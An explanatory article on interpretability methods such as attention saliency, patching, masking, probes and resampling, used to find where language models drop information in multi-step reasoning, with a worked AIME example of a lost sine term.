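# Tracing where language models lose track in multi-step reasoning: saliency and information-flow analysis

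## How a model carries information from one reasoning step to the next

A large language model produces text one piece at a time, predicting each piece from everything before it. Given a hard problem, many models write out intermediate results before answering. The reasoning and answer together are called a *trace*, and a *step* is a stretch of the trace, usually a sentence or a line. Models sometimes lose track of a condition from the question or a result from an earlier step, and the later steps continue without it. Saliency and information-flow analysis is a family of methods for finding where this happens. Researchers estimate how strongly each piece of text influenced later pieces, and look for a place where an influence that should be present is weak or missing.

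### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words, digits or symbols. It turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*, about thirty in a small model. Each layer computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result back to it. The vector that the layers keep updating is called the *residual stream*.

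Inside a layer, the *heads* are the only parts that move information between positions. At position i, a head compares the vector there with the vector at every position j up to and including i, and turns the comparisons into *attention weights* a_ij, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. It then adds this to the residual stream at i:

Σ_j a_ij · x_j · W

Here x_j is the layer below's output vector at position j, and W is a matrix that determines what the head copies. The rest of the layer, the feed-forward part, works on one position at a time. It consists of thousands of *neurons*, each of which responds to some pattern in the vector and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the strength of the response.

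After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the newest position into *logits*, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, which are used to choose the next token. Heads and neurons only add to the residual stream, so, leaving aside a rescaling step, any token's logit is a sum that includes a separate contribution from each of them, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Researchers can therefore ask which part of a model favoured a wrong token.

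The *loss* on a token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave it. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. The *gradient* of the loss with respect to an internal number is the rate at which the loss changes with that number. Suppose an attention head gives an earlier token a weight of 0.2, and the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight is −3. Setting the weight to zero should raise the loss by about 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which would cut the token's probability to about 55% of its original value. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes gradient scores as fast substitutes for actual removal. They are fast because one backward pass through the network yields the gradients for all its internal numbers. They are only estimates because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and a removal is often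 a large one.

### Two routes from an earlier step to a later one

Suppose a model has just worked out the number 36 and needs it a few lines later. One way to carry the number forward is to write "36" in the text, which makes the token part of the input for every later prediction. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's situation to that of a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard before each reset, so anything the person needs to keep has to be on the board.

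The other route is through the model's internal vectors. While processing "36", the layers computed a vector at that position, and attention heads at later positions read from it. This vector can hold more than the number itself. It might also encode that the 36 multiplies a sine and still has to be added to something.

Both routes ultimately depend on the text. Implementations cache information from earlier positions to save computation, but Levy and colleagues point out that the model could recompute everything in this cache from the text. The routes differ in what they can pass on. An attention head in layer 10 reads what layer 9 produced at earlier positions, so a result that forms only in layer 25 is unavailable to the lower layers at later positions until the model writes it down and reads it back as input. Experimenters can also intervene on the routes differently. Editing the written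 "36" changes both, while replacing an internal vector with one from another run, called *patching*, leaves the text unchanged.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, used patching to test whether the internal route matters. They gave three small models, trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, pairs of questions that differ in one word, such as whether a pentagon (or a hexagon) has 5 or 6 sides. After the model had reasoned about both, they copied the residual stream at the decisive reasoning token from one run into the other. In their main example, this shifted the final prediction by up to about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is a complete switch to the other answer. The effect faded in the upper layers, at about the depth where patching the last tokens before the answer began to work, which suggests that the information had moved from the reasoning to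 the answer by then.

### A lost sine term

*Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a study that maps influence between whole steps, includes an abridged version of a model's failed attempt at a problem from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students. The problem asks for the largest possible real part of (75 + 117i)z + (96 + 144i)/z, where z is a complex number of absolute value 4. The model writes z as 4e^(iθ) and correctly derives 300cosθ − 468sinθ from the first half of the expression and 24cosθ + 36sinθ from the second. It copies all four terms into one line and correctly adds the cosine terms to get 324cosθ, but it omits +36sinθ when combining the sine terms and writes only −468sinθ.

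The maximum of 324cosθ − 468sinθ is √(324² + 468²), or about 569. Including the missing term gives 324cosθ − 432sinθ, whose maximum is √(324² + 432²) = 540, the correct answer. AIME answers are whole numbers, and the trace continues with a remark that 569 is not clean, followed by a second attempt that ends at 593. The printed version omits most of that attempt.

Xu and colleagues attribute the error to the model fixating on the dominant term and losing track of the earlier derivation. That may be right, but the model had copied the missing "+ 36" into the line just above, so distance alone can hardly explain the error. At least three different things could have gone wrong right after "−468", where "+ 36" should have come.

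Perhaps no head brought the term to that position. If so, the attention weights from there to both copies of +36sinθ would be close to zero, and *masking* (blocking attention from the position to those tokens) would barely change the logits. But low weights are not enough to show this, because the information can travel indirectly. The word "Sine" just before may already have picked up the term, and the position could get it from there. The vector at the position should therefore also show no sign of the number.

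The term may also have arrived without affecting the output. Then a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a model's internal vectors, might recover 36 or even −432 at the position where the model writes something else. Patching in the vectors for a different term, such as +50sinθ, would still not change the logits.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, found a similar result with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They collected 800 additions of three-digit numbers, chosen so that the model got half of them wrong, and trained probes on the vector at the equals sign. In the deeper layers, several kinds of probe recovered the first digit of the *correct* sum more than 90% of the time. To score that high, a probe must be right on at least four-fifths of the additions the model got wrong. The numbers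 to be added were readable as early as layer 5, but the correct sum only much later, which is evidence against the probe doing the addition itself. Sun and colleagues think it more plausible that the vectors hold partial, noisy information than that the model "knows" the sum. On this view, a probe can clean up the information, but the model's output stage sometimes cannot.

The third possibility is that the term reached this position and raised the logit of "+", but something else raised the logit of "sin" by more. Patching in a different number would then shift the logits, but not enough to change the predicted token, and splitting the logits into their contributions would show some heads and neurons favouring "+" and others favouring "sin". A *knockout*, which sets the output of chosen components to zero, should restore the "+ 36" if it removes the components that favour the wrong token.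 *Failure by Interference* (2025) explains mistakes with balanced parentheses in this way, finding that the model has sound mechanisms but faulty ones overpower them. Nobody has published a test at this position in the AIME trace that would distinguish between the three possibilities.

Some evidence suggests that failed reasoning traces often contain usable information. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, ran two open models on school-level word problems, once with written reasoning and once told to give only the answer. They patched vectors from the reasoning run, one at a time, into the answer-only run. For Llama 3.1 8B, written reasoning failed on roughly 200 problems, and for all but six of these, at least one patch produced the right answer.

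That criterion is generous, because a typical trace offers nearly 3,000 combinations of token and layer to try, and random vectors of matching size still worked in 20.7% of the cases where a real patch had. Patches from verbs also succeeded far more often than patches from the numbers entering a calculation (42% against 13% in Llama), the reverse of what one would expect if the vectors carried stored results. Many successful patches may simply have caused the model to reason afresh in the second run.

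*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026), a follow-up on 25 tasks, is partial evidence against that deflationary reading. Mehrafarin and Konstas computed a direction for each question from its successful and failed patches, then rotated one vector of the answer-only run towards it. Llama's mean accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, with about 19 tokens of output per question, too few for a full chain of reasoning. A single average direction per task did not improve accuracy, so whatever the vectors hold is specific to the question. But they used the correct answers to sort patches into successes and failures, and the directions may contain some of that information, so the 85% does not measure what the model could have done unaided.

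### Four kinds of error

Dropping a term is only one way to reach a wrong answer. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026) reviewed by hand 583 competition-style problems that Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, had failed, and sorted the mistakes into 21 classes. The table lists four broader kinds of mistake that matter for tracing, each with the classes closest to it.

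| Kind of error | Nearest classes in Yoshida and colleagues | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten premise | Ignoring a condition in the problem statement | 53 |
| Dropped intermediate result | Correct conclusion, wrongly copied into the final answer | 37 |
| Wrong recall or calculation | Misremembered theorem or formula | 19 |
| | Wrong numerical calculation | 61 |
| Wrong approach, faithfully carried through | Unsuitable strategy | 18 |

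These error classes correspond only loosely to what goes wrong inside the model, because they describe the written text, and different internal failures can produce the same text. The largest class, with 77 problems, covers theorems that are used where they don't apply or whose conclusions are mishandled. Such a mistake could come from a forgotten condition or a badly remembered theorem, and the text often doesn't show which. Similarly, the lost sine term could be mistaken for an algebra error, a class with 39 problems.

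When a model forgets a premise or drops a result, the right content appears earlier in the text, so it makes sense to ask whether that content reached the later position. This question is less promising for a wrong calculation, since all the inputs may have arrived, as they apparently did in Gemma's additions. A wrong approach need not involve any break in the flow of information. Xu and colleagues describe a model that was given a problem about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola and from the start considered only those aligned with the axes. Every later step drew on that restriction as a good derivation draws on its premises, and the influence between steps looked healthy. A method that measures how well information travels cannot detect that the information was bad to begin with.

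### Patterns that accompany errors and patterns that cause them

If researchers compare many correct and incorrect traces and find weaker attention to the question in the incorrect ones, they have shown that weaker attention is correlated with errors. It causes errors only if stronger attention, with everything else the same, would have prevented some of them.

Such a pattern could have other causes. Difficulty could explain both the weak attention and the error, because hard problems tend to produce wrong answers and long traces, and long traces spread attention over more tokens. The error could also come first. After a model goes wrong, it writes different text, with hesitations and second attempts, and this changes the attention pattern. In the AIME trace, everything after "569" is text of this kind, so it is little evidence of why the sine term vanished.

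Strong attention to an earlier step does not guarantee that the output depends on it, as Zhang and colleagues caution in their study of the R1-based models. They examine a trace that states without justification that "C is 0" and simplifies an expression to 6r² − 4r, losing a constant of −24. When the trace states that "C is 0", one head attends strongly to an earlier remark that 0r³ is just 0 and can be ignored. The model may have confused the two zeros, but showing this would require masking the remark and checking whether "C is 0" disappears. A large internal value may also have no effect on the output, because a later layer may cancel it, according to the survey by Zhang and colleagues. Gradient scores are slightly closer to causal evidence because they estimate what an intervention would do, but confirming the estimate still requires carrying out the intervention.

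All of this work requires the model's weights, the numbers set by training. A company that sells access to a closed model returns only text and perhaps a few probabilities, which aren't enough to compute a gradient or patch a vector, so outsiders can do this work only on models with open weights. Xu and colleagues used open models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the R1 study used models of at most 8 billion, with a caution that its findings may not hold for the full R1 or for OpenAI's o1. For now, only the developers of the strongest closed models can check whether those models lose terms in the same way.

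## Choosing the error, the position and the comparison

Before computing any scores, a researcher has to choose a mistake to study, divide the trace into steps and find something to compare the failure with. A poor choice can produce a clear pattern that has little to do with the mistake.

### Finding the first error

The final answer in the failed AIME trace, 593, is a poor place to look for the cause of the lost sine term. Keeping, omitting or flipping the sign of each of the two small terms, 24cosθ and 36sinθ, gives nine expressions with maxima between about 513 and 599, but none of the maxima is 593. The second attempt therefore probably contains another mistake, and someone analysing the token "593" would be studying that mistake instead of the lost sine term.

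The opening of a trace is no more reliable a place to look for the error. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study of training models on corrections to their own mistakes, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to locate the first mistake in failed solutions. More than 60% of these mistakes came after the 50th step.

Researchers therefore look for the *first error*, the earliest step or token that is wrong given what came before. The last condition is needed because sound reasoning can still produce a wrong result. For instance, the step that computes 569 in the AIME trace is valid given the expression above it. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, counts a later step as wrong if it uses an earlier error to reach a conclusion, but where possible gives it the same error type as the original mistake.

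An error may also become visible long after it began. The gap is short in the AIME trace, where the model generates text expressing doubt about its result almost immediately, but an unjustified assumption can go unnoticed until it leads to a contradiction many steps later.

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRO, a search procedure that finds where an error surfaces in a trace and then looks for its source. A language model judges whether each block of the trace follows from the problem and the earlier blocks, and whether it can serve as a premise for the next block. If a block passes the first test but fails the second, the fault could lie in that block or the next one, so PRO splits both into smaller pieces and checks again. The earliest remaining failure shows where the error surfaces. PRO then lists at most five possible sources,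 rewrites each, checks whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency, and has the model choose the source.

Wang and colleagues tested PRO on 400 solutions to school-level word problems, in which people had marked the first error. It found the marked step in 68% to 81% of the faulty solutions, depending on which of four models did the judging. PRO beat GoV, a method that checks each block only against what precedes it, by at most six points, and tied with it on one model. On 450 medical traces, PRO found 27% to 42% of the errors and GoV 12% to 34%, but PRO also wrongly rejected more of the correct traces. An arithmetic task of adjustable depth provides the best evidence that the gap between source and symptom matters. PRO was a point worse than GoV on the shallowest problems and ten points better on the deepest, where an error can spread through more steps before it surfaces.

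Without the final choice among possible sources, PRO found only 45% of the errors in the word problems, because more sensitive detection had made it worse at locating them. A version with none of the three additions found 56%.

A benchmark can avoid uncertain labels by planting the errors. For *PRISM-Bench*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3 corrupt one randomly chosen step in the solution to each of 1,044 visual puzzles and rewrite everything after it to match. The best model they tested found the corrupted step 62.3% of the time, and GPT-5 found it 52.6% of the time. Planted errors work well for scoring a checker, but they can't show what causes a model's mistakes because the model under study didn't produce them.

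Researchers now often use strong models as judges to locate natural errors. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to mark errors in failed traces, and a second model confirmed 42 of 48 sampled positions. This check supports the claim that the marked steps are wrong, but it doesn't rule out earlier errors. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) used three models and took the earliest marked step when they disagreed. That rule guards against mistaking a consequence of an error for its source, but it favors the judge that flags errors most readily.

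### Tracing an answer back by hand

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, an interactive tool for finding errors in a reasoning trace and following their effects. It splits the trace into sentences and uses a language model to identify the premises of each checkable sentence. It checks facts by searching the web and checks logic with Z3, an automated solver. The display draws arcs from each error to the later steps it affects, and outlines in red the steps that look sound but rest on a faulty premise.

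In one session, a mathematics student examined a 97-step calculation. The final answer was outlined in red, and the student followed the links back to a subtraction where the model wrote that it would borrow from the thousands digit but never reduced that digit. Like the lost sine term, this is a dropped intermediate result.

On 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, ReasonDiag caught 80% of the errors on average, but only 31% of its warnings were right. A simple yes-or-no prompt to GPT-5 caught 66% of the errors, and 43% of its warnings were right. Chen and colleagues accept the false alarms because users have to search the whole trace for an error the tool misses. Sixteen users rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but no comparison group worked from the plain text.

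The tool infers its links from the text alone, so they show which earlier steps a step *should* draw on. They are a useful list of connections to test, but only measurements inside the model can show whether the model used them.

### Errors that decide the outcome

Reasoning models often make a mistake and then correct it. Yang and colleagues therefore count an error as *critical* only if it invalidates the current line of reasoning and the model never corrects or disputes it later in the trace. *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agent failures, likewise excludes repaired errors, along with steps that merely carry out or expose an earlier error.

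It is unclear whether the lost sine term meets this standard. Losing it invalidates the first attempt, but the model then disputes the result, and it may have restored the term in the unprinted part of its second attempt and then made a different error. The omission is a good case for studying how a model loses a term, but a weaker one for explaining why this trace ended in a wrong answer.

*Resampling*, which means regenerating the trace many times from a chosen point, can help decide. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, estimate V_t, the probability that a continuation from step t reaches the right answer, usually from 8 or 16 continuations. Because a model may recover from a bad patch, they then take the best value at this step or any later one:

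V*_t = max V_t′ over all t′ ≥ t

The failing step is the first step where V*_t is 0.1 or less. If a trace sets up a good approach, makes a sign error and builds on it, V*_t is high before the error and near zero after it. In some failed traces V*_t never falls to 0.1, so another attempt from any point might have succeeded. In more than half of the failed traces from two Qwen3 models, V*_t was below the threshold before the model had written anything, so those traces may contain no point where the model lost something it needed.

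An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows how this can mislead. They took 334 hard problems that a small Qwen3 model had failed 128 times each. Continuations from the first error were correct 0.071% of the time, and continuations from just before it 0.073%, so removing the error made almost no difference. The rate rose to 1.56% when the model first wrote a corrected step with a reference solution in view, but only to 0.17% when it wrote the step without one. Most of the gain apparently came from information in the reference solution, and the marked errors were probably symptoms of the model not knowing how to solve the problem.

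A definition can also be too broad. *HPFA* (2026) defines the root cause as the earliest step whose correction can recover the outcome. This works only if the step is actually wrong. If replacing a correct step also counted, the first step would qualify as the root cause for every problem the model sometimes solves, because a different first step could lead to the right answer.

### Cutting the trace into steps

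All of these methods require the reasoning to be divided into steps, but *TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping reasoning early, finds no agreed definition of a step in the literature. Sentences are easy to detect, but a single mathematical inference often spans several. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) notes that dividing the text at line breaks can split a sentence that runs over several lines and merge separate steps written on the same line.

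Xu and colleagues combine punctuation with line breaks to find boundaries, and filter out table lines and strings of bare digits. They checked 100 traces by hand and found 99% of the boundaries correct, with most failures at repeated line breaks. Such a rule may transfer poorly to models that format their text differently. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) reports a similar problem, in which the prompt told models to put each step on its own line but the splitting program looked for blank lines. When models followed the instruction literally, the program counted only one step, and the study had to exclude 0% to 14% of problems, depending on the model.

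Another option is to split the trace at words that typically open a new thought, such as "now". *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compared such a rule with GPT-5 Mini's judgement on 545 traces. The two agreed on 91.5% of steps, and nearly all disagreements were steps the rule had failed to split. Each model needs its own list of words.

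A language model can also divide a trace into steps. In *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces*, a program splits the text into fragments, and a model then marks the gaps where a new step begins. Since the model only places markers, it cannot alter the trace, but the boundaries depend on what that model treats as a step.

The right step size depends on the error. Subhnil and colleagues merge paragraphs until each step has at least 400 tokens, which limits the compute needed for resampling. At that size, the derivation of +36sinθ and the line that drops it could easily fall into one step, hiding the connection between them. Even sentence-sized steps only narrow the search, because errors often depend on a few tokens.

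### What to compare the failure with

Xu and colleagues use a common comparison, between correct and wrong traces for the same prompt. This holds the question constant, but the two texts soon diverge in wording and length, and length alone can shift averaged scores. A trace can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 traces that had reached the right answer despite an error. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model had repaired it, and in seven it was a numerical or algebraic slip that did not affect the answer. The comparison traces therefore need to be checked for errors at the step under study.

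The alternative is to compare the wrong token with the right one at the same position in the failed trace, so that the preceding text is identical for both. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) does this with "−" and "+" in a study of sign errors. This comparison can show which parts of the model favoured the wrong token, but it cannot show what the model does differently when it succeeds.

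Difficulty is the most serious confound when a study pools many problems. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, examines claims that a model's internal state predicts failure very early. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a random correct trace above a random wrong one, with 0.5 meaning chance. It splits into two parts:

AUROC = λ · AUROC(same problem) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(different problems)

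Here λ is the share of correct–wrong pairs that come from the same problem. With 100 problems and ten attempts at each, half of them correct, λ is 1%. With one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and a signal that only tracks problem difficulty can score very well. Bulut reconstructed a published predictor that uses the first four tokens. It scored 0.849 across all problems together, but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem.

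*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.79 for predicting errors from the model's internal state at the first reasoning step, before any error appears in the text. A classifier that uses only the text of that step reaches 0.59. The paper interprets the difference as hidden awareness of error, but the internal state may simply reflect the question's difficulty better than the first written step does. Ruling this out would require comparing attempts at the same problem.

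Uncertainty can also distort gradient scores. The gradient of the loss −log p with respect to the token's own logit is −(1 − p), so its size is 0.01 when the model gives the token a probability of 0.99, and 0.4 when it gives 0.6. Scores can therefore be many times larger at a token the model is unsure of, whether or not the model has lost information. Dividing each score by the total at its position, as Xu and colleagues do, removes this common factor. Even then, it is better to compare the error with places where the model was equally unsure but chose correctly.

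Failing steps tend to come late, and none of the single probes that Subhnil and colleagues tested located them better than a rule based only on the length of the trace. When they compared each failing step with others at a similar relative position in the same trace, a probe's estimate of how likely the answer was to be correct was still lower at the failing step in the 8B model. They detected no difference in the 4B model, which had about a tenth as many cases.

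### Measuring before the error, and testing on new problems

A mistake changes what follows it, so a candidate cause must already be present when the model generates the wrong token. The last position where such a cause can appear is the one just before that token, because at the next position the wrong token is already part of the model's input. Averages over whole traces mix positions from before and after the mistake.

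Measuring early removes only this confound and leaves difficulty, which is present from the start. Heads can also seem informative by chance: if a researcher tests all 1,024 heads in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will seem to distinguish correct from wrong traces even if none really does. The researcher therefore has to test the selected heads on traces that weren't used to select them. Subhnil and colleagues keep all attempts at a problem on the same side of this split, because otherwise a probe could score better by recognising the problem. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* fixes six predictions with numerical thresholds in advance, including one that the wrong sign takes the lead only in the final layers.

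For the lost sine term, a sound procedure would look like this:

1. Work back from 593 to the earliest statement that does not follow from the text before it. The four-term line and the cosine sum are right, so this is the sine line.
2. Identify the token. After "−468" the trace needed "+" and continued with "sin". (The model could also have written "−432" directly, but it had just written out 300 + 24 for the cosines.) All measurements belong at the last token of "−468" or earlier.
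3. Look up the two probabilities. Xu and colleagues sampled tokens at random in proportion to adjusted probabilities, so "sin" may have been an unlucky draw. If "+" was well ahead, there is little internal failure to explain.
4. Resample from just before the sine line and from just after the omission. If both lead to 540 equally often, the omission did not decide the outcome.
5. Cut the text so that the derivation of +36sinθ, the four-term line and the cosine sum are separate steps.
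6. Collect other attempts at the same problem that reach the same four terms and combine them correctly, preferably with similar uncertainty at that point. The cosine sum offers a second comparison within the failed trace, since the model handled +24cosθ correctly there.
7. Write down the expected difference, such as a weaker influence from both copies of "36", and test it on other problems in which a model has to collect terms.

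## Scoring the connection between two tokens

Once researchers have found the wrong token, they can measure how strongly the model drew on each earlier token when predicting it. For the lost sine term, they would score the links from the last token of "−468", where the model chose "sin" over "+", to every earlier token, including those in both copies of +36sinθ. A common score multiplies each attention weight by its gradient.

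### The saliency score

Take one attention weight a and treat the loss L on the chosen token as a function of a alone. For a small change in a, the loss changes by roughly the gradient times the change. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −a, so

L(0) − L(a) ≈ −a · ∂L/∂a

The *saliency score* is the size of this estimate, |a · ∂L/∂a|.

The gradient reflects what the head copies. A head's output is a weighted sum of *value vectors* v_j, one for each position it attends to, so

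∂L/∂a_j = g · v_j

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output. A token scores highly only if the head gives it weight and the vector copied from it affects the loss. A low score is therefore ambiguous. Either the head ignored the token, or the vector it copied made no difference to the prediction. For the sine term, these correspond to two different explanations, that the term never arrived and that it arrived without effect. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at the weight and the gradient separately.

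Some papers, including *Instance-adaptive Zero-shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2024), call this score "neuron saliency". The name is misleading because the formula scores attention weights and doesn't involve the neurons in the feed-forward layers.

### Label words in GPT2-XL

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, used the score to study how a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. They gave GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, one labelled example per class, such as a review followed by "Sentiment: Positive", and then a new text to label. In each layer, they averaged the scores over three groups of links:

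- S_wp, from the example texts to the label words that follow them
- S_pq, from the label words to the final position, where the model predicts the new label
- S_ww, between all other pairs of words

S_wp was high and S_pq low in the early layers, while S_pq dominated in the later layers. Both were usually above S_ww. Wang and colleagues inferred that information from the examples first gathers at the label words and then moves to the final position.

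To test the first half of this account, they set the attention from the label words to all preceding text to zero in either the first five layers or the last five. Isolating the label words this way in the first five layers changed the predictions considerably. Doing so in the last five, or isolating other words chosen at random, made little difference.

They measured changes in both the chosen label and the five most probable next words, since a label can stay the same by chance. For one news item, the model still chose "World" over the other labels after the early isolation. But its five most probable next words, which had included "World", "Technology" and "Politics", were now a line break, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A".

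For the later layers, Wang and colleagues used attention weights without gradients. They treated the final position's attention to each label word as a prediction of the label the model would choose, and the AUROC of this prediction approached 0.8 in the deep layers. This is only a correlation, and it is with the label the model chose, whether or not that label was correct. A further experiment gives some causal support. They trained multipliers for the attention to label words, using four extra examples per class, and mean accuracy rose from 51.9% to 68.6%. Putting the extra examples in the prompt instead lowered accuracy to 46.9%.

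In this study, the score suggested a route for information flow, and an intervention confirmed part of it. All the tasks were classification without written reasoning, so the score may be less reliable on a long reasoning trace.

### Zeroing a weight and masking a token

Suppose a head attends to three tokens, A, B and C, with attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For simplicity, each value vector is a single number, 0.1 for A, 2 for B and 4 for C, and the loss falls by 0.5 for each unit increase in the head's output. The output is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.06.

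| Token | Weight | Value | Saliency score | Loss change if the weight is zeroed | Loss change if the token is masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.03 | +0.03 | −0.72 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.30 | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| C | 0.1 | 4 | 0.20 | +0.20 | +0.16 |

Token A receives most of the attention but has the lowest score, because the head copies almost nothing from it. Setting its weight to zero without changing the other two lowers the output to 1.00 and raises the loss by 0.03, exactly as the score predicts.

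Masking removes the token before the softmax, so the remaining weights again add up to 1. Without A, the weights of B and C grow from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25, the output rises to 2.5, and the loss changes by −0.5 × 1.44 = −0.72. The token with the lowest score thus has the largest effect under masking, and removing it improves the prediction. In general, masking token j changes the output o by

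a_j · (o − v_j) / (1 − a_j)

The score compares a token's value with zero, while masking compares it with the average the head was already producing. The score therefore doesn't capture how a token with a low value dilutes the others.

The difference matters when researchers choose links by saliency and then test them by masking. *Visual Thoughts* (2025), a study of reasoning about images, computes saliency scores and also masks attention by setting entries to minus infinity before the softmax. Wang and colleagues describe setting the attention weights themselves to zero, which is closer to what the score estimates, although they zeroed many weights at once.

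The same gradients can predict the effect of masking if the calculation includes the change in every weight. Masking A changes the three weights by −0.6, +0.45 and +0.15. Multiplying these changes by their gradients, −0.05, −1 and −2, and adding the products gives a predicted effect of 0.03 − 0.45 − 0.30 = −0.72.

Masking can also miss a connection when a text contains the same information twice. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) gives an example of three tokens with attention weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0. Masking either of the first two tokens leaves the output at 1, because the softmax shifts the weight to the other copy. Only masking both changes the output. Edin and colleagues call this *attention self-repair* and found it in every input they examined, averaging 65 to 1,200 times per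 input depending on the model and dataset.

The failed AIME trace contains +36sinθ twice before the error, so a masking test should block both copies together. In the example by Edin and colleagues, the saliency score still gives both copies credit because it is computed from the weights after the softmax. Gradients with respect to the softmax inputs are zero for both copies, since slightly increasing one copy's input shifts weight from the other without changing the output.

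### Choosing the sign and the loss

A layer has many heads, and papers combine their scores in different ways. Wang and colleagues add up a · ∂L/∂a over the heads and then take the absolute value. *Improving Complex Reasoning with Dynamic Prompt Corruption* (2025) does the same when it applies the score to written reasoning. Yuan and colleagues take the absolute value for each head before adding, as do Xu and colleagues in their study of the AIME trace. *Concise and Organized Perception Facilitates Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) also uses this per-head version and credits it to Wang and colleagues, though they mention it only in a footnote, as an alternative with similar results.

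When analyzing errors, it can matter whether we add the heads' contributions or take their absolute values first. If one head contributes +0.3 and another −0.3, adding first gives 0, while taking absolute values first gives 0.6. When heads conflict, as they would if something had outweighed the sine term, adding first can make a strong connection look like a missing one. Taking absolute values first shows the connection but loses the sign of each head's contribution.

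Xu and colleagues drop the signs because positive and negative scores would cancel out when they average over whole steps, and they leave signed scores to future work. An analysis of a single token doesn't need that averaging, so it can keep the sign for every head.

Papers also differ in where they measure the loss. Yuan and colleagues measure it where the model states its answer. Because the answer doesn't always come last, they find it by searching for typical phrases. The gradient of this loss also reaches attention weights at earlier positions, so it can score a link between two words of the prompt by its effect on the answer. In a long failed trace, though, the answer may reflect a later mistake, as the answer 593 probably does.

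Xu and colleagues instead compute a separate loss for every generated token and keep only the attention weights in that token's row, which must be the row of the position just before it, where the model makes the prediction. Their method covers every step of the reasoning but counts only direct reads. If the word "Sine" had picked up the +36 and the model then read it from there, the scores would show a link to "Sine" and possibly none to "+36".

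Another choice is whether to take the loss on the wrong token, which the model produced, or on the right one. When only two tokens are plausible, this makes less difference than one might expect. The gradient of the loss on token c with respect to the logit of token k is

p_k − 1 if k = c, and p_k otherwise

Suppose "sin" has a probability of 0.8 and "+" has 0.2. For the loss on "sin", the gradients for the two logits are −0.2 and +0.2. For the loss on "+", they are +0.8 and −0.8. Switching from the first loss to the second therefore multiplies every gradient further back in the model by −4. Taking absolute values and dividing by the total makes the two sets of scores identical. Researchers cannot use scores of this kind to tell whether a link favoured the right token or the wrong one. The two sets can differ if a third token is plausible, such as the start of a direct "−432".

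A contrastive score avoids the problem by using the difference between the two logits instead of a loss. A 2023 paper, *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*, computes both ordinary and contrastive scores for the first token of the answer, although it scores input tokens rather than attention weights. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP*, a Google DeepMind study of gradient estimates, that a logit difference suits such estimates because it is linear in the final logits. But the score depends on which alternative token is chosen, and that choice can be arbitrary when several continuations make sense.

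### When the model is confident

The formula for the logit gradients also implies that the scores approach zero as the probability of the chosen token approaches 1, even when the model depends heavily on one earlier token.

Suppose only two tokens are plausible, the chosen one leads by 12 logits, and a single attention link supplies 10 of those 12. Removing the link would cut the lead to 2 and raise the loss from almost zero to 0.127. The gradient estimate of that increase is 0.00006, about 2,000 times too small. Measuring the change in the logit difference instead would give the link a score of 10.

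Xu and colleagues divide each score by its row total, which removes these differences in confidence. They add 10⁻⁸ to the total to prevent division by zero. In the example with tokens A, B and C, the shares are 5.7%, 56.6% and 37.7%, and they would stay the same if all the gradients were a hundred times smaller.

This *row normalisation* makes positions comparable but discards the overall size of the scores at each position. A closing bracket that the model was certain to write counts as much as the token where it dropped the sine term. Because the scores are shares, the question's share can also fall just because the current step's scores have risen.

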